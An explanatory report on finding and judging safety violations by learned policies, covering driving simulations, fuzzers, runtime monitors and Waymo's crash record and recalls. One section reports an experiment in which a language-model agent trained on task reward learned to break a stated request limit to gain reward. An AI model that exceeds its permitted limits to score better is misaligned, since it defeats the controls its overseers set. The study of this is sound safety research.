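| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 (0.4%) | Unavoidable behaviour of simulated traffic (55.6%), scenarios that began with a collision (41.7%), the policy (2.7%) |

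By this count the policy caused five avoidable collisions, about one per 8,800 Waymax scenarios. The policy's developers made these judgments, though they published videos of the incidents. The scenarios are short, at 8 to 14 seconds. In longer simulations the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, but a simulator contains only the dangers its designers put in, so this figure can't be compared with accident rates on roads.

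These results suggest that, in simulation, a policy can learn to have few collisions without a separate constraint if it gets a very large amount of practice. Later projects suggest that the method is less dependable than its best result implies. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on GIGAFLOW's ideas but did not match its performance. Its cars ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at the stop lines of traffic lights and relied too much on others to make room.

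More varied training can also reduce collisions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on ten maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests with reactive traffic, compared with 3.8% for policies trained on 50,000 maps. For policies trained on 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving data reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Such data could help on real roads because, according to *SPACeR* (2025), a policy trained only with copies of itself may behave in ways that human drivers don't expect.

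### Permission limits for a language-model agent

An experiment outside driving isolates the effect of a penalty for violations more clearly. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do office and software tasks with tools. In one type of task, the model has to complete computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the service accepts requests beyond it, and these extra requests let the model finish more work.

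Shen built every task so that the model could reach the goal within the limit but could always earn more by breaking the limit. A program confirmed both conditions by running one permitted solution and one violation that scored higher than any permitted solution could. One copy of the model then trained on the task reward alone. Another lost one point if it broke a rule at any time during the episode. The penalty matches the definition of a functional fault, since a later correction doesn't erase the violation.

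The test consisted of 24 new tasks, each attempted twice under a tight limit and twice under a looser one.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the minimum goal, tight limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reached it without a violation, tight limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done, looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

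Testing only whether the goal was met would show no difference between the three models. Measuring the work would favor the model trained on the task reward, but its extra output under the tight limit came largely from requests it wasn't allowed to make. The model trained with the penalty did slightly more work than the untrained one and broke the limit less often. It also used most of the extra allowance when the limit was looser, so it hadn't just learned to send fewer requests.

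The model learned the violation even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded it. By the end of training, 97.9% of attempts under the tight limit contained a profitable violation. The penalty was also less effective once a model had learned to break the limit. When Shen continued training such a model with the penalty, it still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 without the penalty.

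The learned caution partly carried over to unfamiliar tasks. On 32 such tasks in which the approval rules changed along the way, the model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward and 67.2% for the untrained model. When permissions also changed, the rates were only 56%, 45% and 42%, respectively.

These results come from one small model, and the 48 attempts cover only 24 tasks, so they are not 48 independent tests. The tasks are also deliberately extreme, because breaking a rule always increases the reward. A penalty can prevent violations more easily here than on a road, because rewards are bounded and a one-point penalty can exceed everything gained from a violation. Shen's program also counts every request and compares the total with a known limit, so it detects violations without error. With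 a less reliable check, training would punish some safe behaviour and miss some violations.

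## How are faulty states found, and can they be predicted?

After writing the requirements, testers have to find episodes that violate them. A well-trained agent seldom fails, so most tests find no violation. If an agent fails in one test out of a thousand, a tester who picks tests at random needs a thousand tests on average to find one failure. At 18 seconds per test, roughly the pace of Kang and colleagues' experiments in CARLA, that takes five hours.

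Testers can use the reward to search for failures only if it drops gradually as the agent gets closer to one, and Lin and colleagues show that it often doesn't. In such a search, the tester keeps the tests with the lowest rewards and varies them slightly, aiming to lower the reward further until the agent fails. In their version of Cart-Pole, the agent passes a test if it keeps the cart on the track and the pole upright for 500 steps, which always earns 500 points. A cart that stays near the centre scores the same as one that almost leaves the track, so the tester can't tell from the reward which passing test came closer to failure.

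The reward can also be a poor guide to where failures are. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, some safe landings earned low rewards although the failures were in a different part of the test range. In Mountain Car, low rewards did surround the failures. This is almost inevitable, because Lin and colleagues count a test as failed if the car needs more than 200 steps, and the reward is minus the number of steps. The reward therefore measures how close the car came to that limit, much like a robustness value.

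### Starting with the hardest tasks

Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, uses the tester's knowledge of the task, not the reward. Each test is a starting configuration, which in Cart-Pole consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The tester specifies which values of each variable make the task hardest. In Cart-Pole these are the extremes, because the system then starts farthest from balance. The method tests such values early and spreads the remaining tests as evenly as possible.

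The method places each new test in the largest gap left by earlier ones. Suppose a test consists of one number between 0 and 1, and the earlier tests were at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap between two tests, 0.5, is 0.2 away from the nearest test, but the end point 1 is 0.3 away, so the next test goes near 1 and the one after that near 0.5. When a test consists of several numbers, the method first sets the number that has the largest gap. It then sets the others in the same way, looking only at earlier tests with a similar value for that first number. The method tends to test the ends of each range early, so if the hardest values are in the middle, a formula swaps the middle and the ends.

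Lin and colleagues tested agents that failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows how many tests some of the methods needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot with 47 starting values. MDPFuzz and the diversity search by Mazouni and colleagues both use the reward.

| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
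|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |

On Cart-Pole, both reward-guided methods did several times worse than picking tests at random. On Mountain Car, where the reward tracks the deadline, MDPFuzz did best by far, though its figure leaves out the 2,000 passing tests it needs beforehand. On Humanoid, Prior Random Testing's advantage over the diversity search could be due to chance.

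The method depends on a good guess about which situations are hard. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues guessed that starting at rest at the bottom of the valley would be hardest, but most failures began somewhat closer to the goal, which slowed the search. Guessing is harder for a driving test with dozens of settings. Lin and colleagues suggest adding more vehicles, but a policy can cope with heavy traffic and still fail in lighter traffic, as the work on relaxations showed. Spreading tests evenly is meant to catch such failures, though more slowly.

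### How STARLA builds new episodes from old ones

STARLA, the method for which Zolfagharian and colleagues defined faulty states, uses the reward and two other measures to guide its search. It tests agents that learn a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the reward they can still collect after taking that action.

STARLA starts by grouping states to which the agent assigns similar Q-values. It divides each Q-value by a number d, rounds the result up, and groups states whose results match for every action. With d = 1, a state with Q-values of 12.3 for "left" and 11.8 for "right" becomes (13, 12), and so does a state with 12.9 and 11.1. In Cart-Pole, this reduced about 250,000 different states to 1,035 groups.

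Next, STARLA trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to recognise episodes with a functional fault. The input for each episode is a list of ones and zeros showing which groups the episode visited, but not in which order. For Cart-Pole, the training data came from 2,111 episodes, of which 733 had a functional fault. Most of the 2,111 were ordinary runs of the trained agent. The rest came from the agent's training, and later episodes were more likely to be chosen because they are closer to its final behaviour.

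On episodes held back for checking, the forest was right 97% of the time in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. Its accuracy depends on the size of the groups. In Cart-Pole, it was 77% with only four groups, and with almost 200,000 tiny groups it was 63%, about the same as calling every episode harmless. The forest was given complete episodes, including the states just before any fault, so these figures don't show that it can predict a fault early.

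The search then looks for episodes that do well on any of three objectives:

- *Low reward*, because a sensible reward function usually captures some unsafe behaviour.
- *High fault probability*, as estimated by the forest. This can flag a car that earns full reward by driving too fast to stay in control.
- *Low certainty*, which is the average gap between the probability of the chosen action and that of the runner-up. If the agent prefers "left" by 52% to 48%, the gap is 0.04, and a slight change to what it observes could reverse the choice.

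STARLA creates new episodes in two ways. *Crossover* takes two episodes that pass through the same group of states and swaps everything after that point. For example, if the cart drifts right into the group in one episode and leaves the track after the group in another, the new episode joins the drift to the exit. This needs no simulation, but the result may be impossible, since the cart can be in different places in states with equal Q-values. *Mutation* changes one state slightly, for example by moving the cart or tilting the pole, and then lets the agent continue in the simulator. For a car with a camera, the change could be a darker image or dust on the lens.

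After up to ten rounds, STARLA runs the collected episodes in the simulator to check that they are possible and end in a fault. If the agent chooses a different action from the one in the episode, STARLA shows it the recorded state instead of the actual one. If the agent still chooses differently, STARLA discards the episode.

Some of the faults therefore occur only because the agent received a slightly false observation. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this by arguing that real sensors are imperfect and that the substituted states were very similar to the originals. In Cart-Pole, 94% were within a cosine distance of 0.25. This is weak evidence of similarity, because cosine distance compares only the proportions between the numbers in each state and ignores their size. A cart slightly off centre and one near the edge of the track can have a distance of zero.

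### How many more faults STARLA finds

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing, using the same number of simulator episodes for each. STARLA needs a set of ordinary runs to start from. One comparison left these runs out of STARLA's total, as if the agent's developer had supplied them, and the other included them. The figures for STARLA are averages over 20 searches.

| Task | Starting runs | Episodes allowed | Faults, STARLA | Faults, random testing | Difference |
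|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | Free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | +32% |
| Cart-Pole | Counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | +25% |
| Mountain Car | Free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | +19% |
| Mountain Car | Counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | +11% |

All four differences are statistically significant, but the faults weren't rare. Random testing found a fault in 33% of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of Mountain Car episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that the standard reward functions do little to prevent such faults. They expect far fewer in real systems. The results are therefore weak evidence about agents like Lin and colleagues', which fail in about one test in a thousand. With so few faults to learn from, the random forest might not work at all.

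The forest's high accuracy also didn't carry over to the new episodes. The search proposed about 5,300 episodes for Cart-Pole and 2,800 for Mountain Car, but at most 2,367 and 466 of them were real faults. Some of the rest were included because of a low reward or low certainty, and others were probably impossible combinations. The comparison covers only the complete method and random testing, so it doesn't show how much each of the three objectives contributes.

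Both tasks are simple, and their simulations are fast. A search took 89 minutes for Cart-Pole and 65 for Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that on tasks like these, a tester may find more faults by running random tests for the same length of time. STARLA is meant for simulators in which each run takes a lot of computation, but these experiments don't include one.

Faults can also help explain when an agent fails. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained decision trees to separate faulty from harmless episodes, which produced short rules based on the groups of states. According to one rule, a Cart-Pole episode is faulty if the cart gets close to the right-hand edge with the pole leaning strongly to the right, without first having been in a milder position farther from the edge. They write that the agent then has no choice but to push the cart to the right and off the track. But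 a falling pole isn't a functional fault by their definition, so a policy that put the requirement first would let the pole fall instead.

### Six methods with twelve hours each

Kang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, giving random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on Mountain Car, the two-legged BipedalWalker robot and CARLA. They repeated every run five times and counted only failures that a second policy avoided.

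The fuzzers differ in how they choose the next test:

- MDPFuzz makes small changes to earlier tests and favours those where the change strongly affects the reward.
- CureFuzz looks for unfamiliar situations, which it recognises by how badly one network predicts the output of another.
- G-Model trains a generative model on normal tests and adjusts it to produce unusual ones.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if it resembles previous tests.
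- QDFuzz is Kang and colleagues' name for the diversity search.

The table shows the averages for CARLA. To measure how varied the failed tests were, Kang and colleagues clustered them twice, by starting configuration and by what happened during the drive. Every method had at least two clusters on every task.

| Method | Tests run | Failed tests | Share that failed | Clusters of starts | Clusters of drives |
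|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 6.61% | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 1,909 | 291 | 15.19% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 6.33% | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 7.92% | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 3.81% | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 9.02% | 4.0 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most failures, but its failed drives fell into only two clusters, fewer clusters than random testing's failures formed. It probably found a weakness and then produced many variations of it. Its number of failed tests also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of more than half the average.

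The failure totals include both collisions and cars that hit nothing but missed the 200-step limit. A fuzzer could therefore score well by placing traffic so that a cautious car has to wait. This matters most for MDPFuzz, which produces many similar failures, so its 291 may be all late arrivals, all collisions or any mixture. In Mountain Car, lateness is the only way to fail in these tests, whereas Zolfagharian and colleagues counted only crossings of the left-hand border, so the two sets of results concern different faults. A tester interested in collisions would need separate counts for each reason a test failed.

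The ranking also depends on whether time or the number of tests is limited. On BipedalWalker, 5.56% of QDFuzz's tests failed, compared with 3.32% of MDPFuzz's. But MDPFuzz ran almost three times as many tests in 12 hours, so it found more failures (11,945 compared with 7,330). SeqDivFuzz ran only 7,413 tests and found 97 failures, while random testing ran almost 445,000 tests. If each test took an hour on a real robot, the time spent choosing it would hardly matter, and QDFuzz would find more failures than MDPFuzz.

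MDPFuzz found the most failures in Kang and colleagues' study. In Lin and colleagues' study, it needed more tests than random testing on three of the four tasks, though the difference on Humanoid was tiny. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure, while Kang and colleagues counted all failures in 12 hours. A method that varies tests that have already found failures gains most of its advantage after the first failure. Kang and colleagues also tested agents that failed more often and used a later version of MDPFuzz.

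### Searching for different faults

A developer learns more from ten different failures than from a thousand similar ones. Mazouni and colleagues therefore use *quality diversity*, a family of search methods that look for solutions that are both good and different from one another. Here, a good solution is a test in which the agent does badly. The tester picks a few numbers that describe the agent's behaviour during a run, and the search looks for bad runs across the whole range of those numbers.

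In the two comparisons, this search did not find clearly more varied failures than random testing. On BipedalWalker, its failures formed 16.4 clusters of behaviour on average, against 15.8 for random testing, and on CARLA they formed fewer clusters than those from random testing. Lin and colleagues found that its starting configurations were tightly bunched because it kept varying tests that had already failed. It missed a group of Cart-Pole failures that began near the left end of the range.

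Part of the difficulty is deciding when two failures are different. Kang and colleagues call two failed tests unique if either the start or the path differs even slightly, so a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions counts twice. Their clusters are a stricter measure of difference. In a sample from BipedalWalker, the robot fell forwards from an unsteady slow walk in one cluster and backwards after failing to regain its footing in another, which suggests the clusters reflect different weaknesses. But varied starts don't guarantee varied behaviour, since SeqDivFuzz had the most clusters of starts on BipedalWalker and the fewest clusters of behaviour.

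Kang and colleagues also examined whether the failures help to repair an agent. They trained the BipedalWalker agent further on failures from one method, then ran all six methods on it again. After training on QDFuzz's failures, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer failures and G-Model 20% fewer, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. Only training on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number found by every method, by between 2% and 80%, even though SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest failures. This is one robot in one game, but it shows why developers should check a repair with a different method from the one that supplied the failures.

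### Searching for likely faults

A search can also produce failures that would almost never happen in practice, such as a sensor that reports wildly wrong positions for several seconds. *Adaptive stress testing* tries to avoid this by searching for the most likely way to make a system fail. The tester, rather than the tested system, is trained by reinforcement learning. It learns to choose disturbances and gets more reward for those that are both harmful and probable.

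*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules and mathematical optimisation, so it isn't a learned policy. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the tester adds errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. These errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance, and at 50 metres the standard deviation is 2 metres along the road.

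If a is the error at one step and p(a) its probability density, the testing agent receives

log p(a) at each step before the end

and, when the run ends,

0 if the truck collides, or −α − c × d_min if it doesn't

where d_min is the truck's smallest distance to another vehicle during the run, and α and c are weights. Adding up the logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability density of the whole sequence of errors, so among sequences that cause a collision, the most likely one scores highest. The distance term gives the search a direction before it has found any collision, which the Cart-Pole reward can't do.

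Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generative model to produce sequences of errors, keeps the 30% of sequences that bring the truck closest to another vehicle, trains the model on those, and repeats.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
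| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% is a measure of how well the testing agent learned, not of how often the truck crashes. With random errors from the same bell curve, the truck had no collision in 2,000 runs, which is consistent with any rate below about 0.15% in this scenario. (A simple textbook driver model collided in 40.1% of such runs.)

Adaptive stress testing aims for likely failures, but the failures it found all followed a similar pattern and were far less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling. The testing agent's reward is a weighted sum, so it has the same weakness as a driving reward. If the weight α is large, causing a collision matters more than keeping the errors plausible. In a preliminary comparison, raising α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with a collision from 45% to 96%, but lowered the average log-probability from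 −2,465 to −5,360.

The probabilities are also accurate only if the model of the errors is. This model treats the error at each step as independent of the last, so it counts a sensor placing a vehicle 2 metres too far away for several seconds as extremely unlikely, though a badly calibrated sensor could do that. Warner and colleagues present the bell curve as a limit that a sensor has to meet, rather than as a measurement of any real sensor.

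They then checked whether the truck could have avoided the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling. They called four unavoidable, because at some point the truck would have needed to brake harder than its limit of 7 m/s², and blamed the planner for the other five. As with the pedestrian behind the parked van, whether a collision is unavoidable depends on the moment at which it is judged. The required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of these four.

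Warner and colleagues looked for patterns in the errors from 300 collisions found by adaptive stress testing, to make the failures useful to engineers. Errors along the road fell into three groups and mattered more than sideways errors. The errors just before a collision had the most influence.

### Warning during a drive

Testing can't cover every situation, so a car's policy may still fail in one that wasn't tested. A monitor that predicts the violation could leave time to brake or hand over to a safe controller. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) adapted STARLA's random forest to make such predictions.

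SMARLA groups states by their Q-values in the same way, but updates its list of visited groups at every step while the agent is running. Each tree in the forest estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation, and SMARLA calculates

average ± 1.96 × σ / √m

where σ is the standard deviation of the trees' estimates and m is the number of trees. It raises an alarm when the upper end of this range reaches 50%. Suppose that 100 trees give an average of 45% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The range is then about 39% to 51%, so SMARLA raises an alarm. Using the average or the lower end instead would usually bring later alarms and fewer false ones.

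(The range describes how much the trees disagree, not how uncertain the outcome of the drive is. With 1,000 trees and the same disagreement, it would shrink to between 43% and 47% and there would be no alarm, although nobody had learned anything new about the drive.)

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 episodes each of Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and a driving task. In the driving task, a car on a three-lane highway earns reward for speed and loses reward for collisions. Each episode lasts at most 30 steps.

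| Task | Violations | Predicted | False alarms | Average steps from alarm to violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 | 99 | 11 | 105 |
| Mountain Car | 132 | 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Highway | 59 | 40 | 46 | 3 |

In the two simple tasks, SMARLA predicted every violation with most of the episode still to come. On the highway, it missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall of over 96% for the highway after ten steps, but these are averages weighted towards the safe drives, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 94% of drives correctly because that many were safe.

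The warnings reportedly come about halfway through an episode. On the highway, this is about three steps before the collision on average, and only one step in the worst case. Whether a car could still brake in time depends on its speed and the length of a step. Counting how often the car had visited each group, rather than only whether it had, eventually made the predictions more accurate but raised the number of false alarms to 67.

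False alarms become a bigger problem when violations are rarer. Suppose a better policy collides in one drive out of 10,000, and the monitor still catches 68% of collisions and raises a false alarm in 4.9% of safe drives. It would raise about 490 false alarms in those 10,000 drives, or around 700 for each collision it predicts. If every alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more accidents than it prevents.

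SMARLA also depends on the agent's Q-values and has no other information about the situation. If the network can't distinguish a pale lorry from open road, its Q-values will be similar for both. SMARLA may therefore miss the collisions that the Q-values predict least well. It ignores any group of states that never occurred in its training data and relies on the rest. Zolfagharian and colleagues also mention the option of stopping the agent in such cases, though stopping a car in a fast lane would be more dangerous than stopping a cart.

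Kang and colleagues trained a separate monitor on the failures found by each of their six methods, using the BipedalWalker robot's observations and actions. The monitors were usually more than 95% accurate, even on failures found by methods other than the one they were trained on. The lowest accuracy was about 93%, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 5.2%. This suggests that the robot's falls have much in common, whichever method finds them.

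The task was easier than SMARLA's. For each failed run, the monitor received the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already have been toppling, and for each successful run it received 25 steps from a random point. Failures made up 30% of the data, but the robot fell in only 1.6% of random tests. A monitor in use would also have to check the latest 25 steps at every moment, so a low rate of false alarms per check could add up to a high rate per run. Kang and colleagues show that a program can recognise a fall that is about to happen, but they don't report how early it could do so.

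## How are violations judged once vehicles are on public roads?

A car on a public road has no reward total, but its fleet has an average record. If the fleet crashes less often per mile than human drivers do, its operator can argue that an occasional violation matters little. US regulators have nevertheless treated repeated violations as defects. The clearest evidence concerns Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, which has both a well-documented crash record and a series of recalls. (The crash data and recall reports don't separate learned software from hand-written software, so they are evidence about how people judge violations rather than about reinforcement learning.)

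### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers, using the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area up to June 2026. By its count, the cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (841 fewer), 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death (55 fewer), and 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed.

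The reduction varies by type of crash. The table covers crashes with any reported injury.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

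All six differences are statistically significant. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the count doesn't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit someone from those in which someone hit it. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, unlike nuPlan's rule for simulated collisions. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, so if a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash doesn't count. Police records treat human drivers the same way.

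The largest reduction, 95% for serious crashes, is based on the fewest events. If 55 fewer crashes amount to a 95% reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and Waymo had about three. A 95% Poisson interval for a count of three runs from roughly 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the upper end, and treating the human figure as exact, Waymo's rate would be about 85% lower. The same calculation for all injury crashes, of which Waymo had about 183, gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%. The count of serious crashes also leaves out any case for which Waymo couldn't get the police report in time, and one or two such cases would matter when the total is about three.

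### How Waymo built the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of the miles driven in the same areas. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

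The benchmark also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars belong to the human population, whereas a crash between a human driver and a Waymo usually involves only one Waymo. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit these cities. Without this correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers would fall from about 1,024 to 696, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%, so the correction doesn't account for most of the difference. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer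 than they are.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but the method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat it. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, separately reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or other companies because only Waymo's mileage was available. If an operator doesn't publish its mileage, outsiders can't check a defence based on its average crash rate.

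I think the evidence is strong that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets. The evidence is much weaker for deaths alone, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

### Recalls for specific behaviour

In the US, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When the defect is in software, the company can fix it remotely and may have updated every car before it files.

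Four reports that Waymo submitted between May 2025 and July 2026 each concern a different kind of behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with gates and chains, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded roads, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers construction zones on freeways.

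| Report | Behaviour | Vehicles | Events described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, May 2025 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | 16 collisions, no injuries | New software, on all cars by 26 December 2024 |
| NHTSA, December 2025 | Passing school buses with lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | New software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 |
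| NHTSA, May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for deep water on faster roads | 3,791 | One car, with nobody in it | Interim limits on where and when the cars drive |
| NHTSA, July 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries on three days | New software, on all cars by 29 June 2026, and changes to operations |

Only the first recall involved collisions, and none of the 16 crashes injured anyone. For each recall, Waymo reported that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the affected software. Unlike one driver's habit of ignoring school buses, a flaw in shared software can appear wherever the fleet meets the same situation. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Such a flaw is also easier to correct, since one update reaches the whole fleet.

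The school-bus violations came from a conflict between staying stopped for a bus and not holding it up. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict others' intentions. The software then sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The correction stopped the software from prioritizing not impeding the bus over staying stopped.

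In the construction zones, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In terms of the rulebooks described earlier, Waymo had to correct the order of its rules in both recalls.

Waymo's crash comparison could hardly have revealed the school-bus problem, because no collision resulted. The comparison also pools all software releases, so a new release that behaves worse in one situation barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

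The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the behaviour was safe. If the 12 cited cases were the only ones, even a 22% risk of collision per passing would have produced no collisions 5% of the time. The true risk is probably far lower, but 12 cases are too few to show that.

### Five other vehicles passed the same bus

Violations continued after the school-bus fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate vehicles, described a later case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth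 vehicle had passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the vehicle behind it.

The Waymo did fairly well compared with the other traffic, since it stopped and asked while several drivers carried on. It still violated the law, as did the other five. A person gave the wrong answer, so a developer looking for the cause has to examine the remote-assistance procedure as well as the driving software. A tester who counts faulty states treats the case the same way whichever of them was responsible.

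In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had installed the fix on every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the number of citations depends on how often someone records and reports a violation.

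### Which events an operator has to report

NHTSA collects crash reports from operators of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. As Waymo describes the rule, an operator must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, an injury or a death. This threshold is much lower than the one for human drivers, whose crashes usually enter the records only if the police file a report. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes with the automation engaged would have warranted a police report.

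The rule also applies when the vehicle may not have been at fault. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation even though, as in the parked-van example, the collision may have been unavoidable once the child ran out.

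However, the reporting threshold depends on a crash, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone has violated a requirement but caused no reportable crash. NHTSA learned of the first school-bus case from the media. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the investigation, recorded one incident, no crashes and no injuries, and described the problem as "traffic safety violations".

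The document also gives the fleet's mileage, then about two million miles a week. Waymo uses its mileage to show that crashes are rare, while NHTSA's investigators used it to infer that similar violations had probably already happened. Both inferences are sound, because a behaviour that is rare per mile can still occur often in a fleet that drives enough miles.

Much of the later evidence came from schools. Some of their buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a Waymo that passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Such an event would not appear in a crash database unless the car hit someone.

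### Should a good average excuse a violation?

The best-known argument for judging by total harm comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They modelled allowing automated cars on the roads once they crash slightly less often than human drivers, and compared this with waiting years for much safer cars. Deploying earlier prevented more harm in their model, because during the wait human drivers have crashes that the imperfect cars would have avoided.

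By Waymo's figures, its cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. If Waymo had parked a fleet driving two million miles a week until it fixed the school-bus behaviour, and human drivers had covered those miles at the benchmark rate, there would have been about six more injury crashes each week. Anyone who wanted to stop the whole fleet over the 12 citations would have to justify those extra crashes.

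The argument for judging by violation is that a repeatable breach has a cause that someone can find and remove. Avoiding crashes at intersections doesn't depend on driving past stopped school buses, so the company can fix the school bus problem and still avoid those crashes. An average safety record is useful for deciding whether a fleet should be on the road at all, but it is a poor reason for leaving a known flaw in place. The requirement to stop also protects the children getting off the bus, who gain little from fewer crashes elsewhere if the cars keep driving past them.

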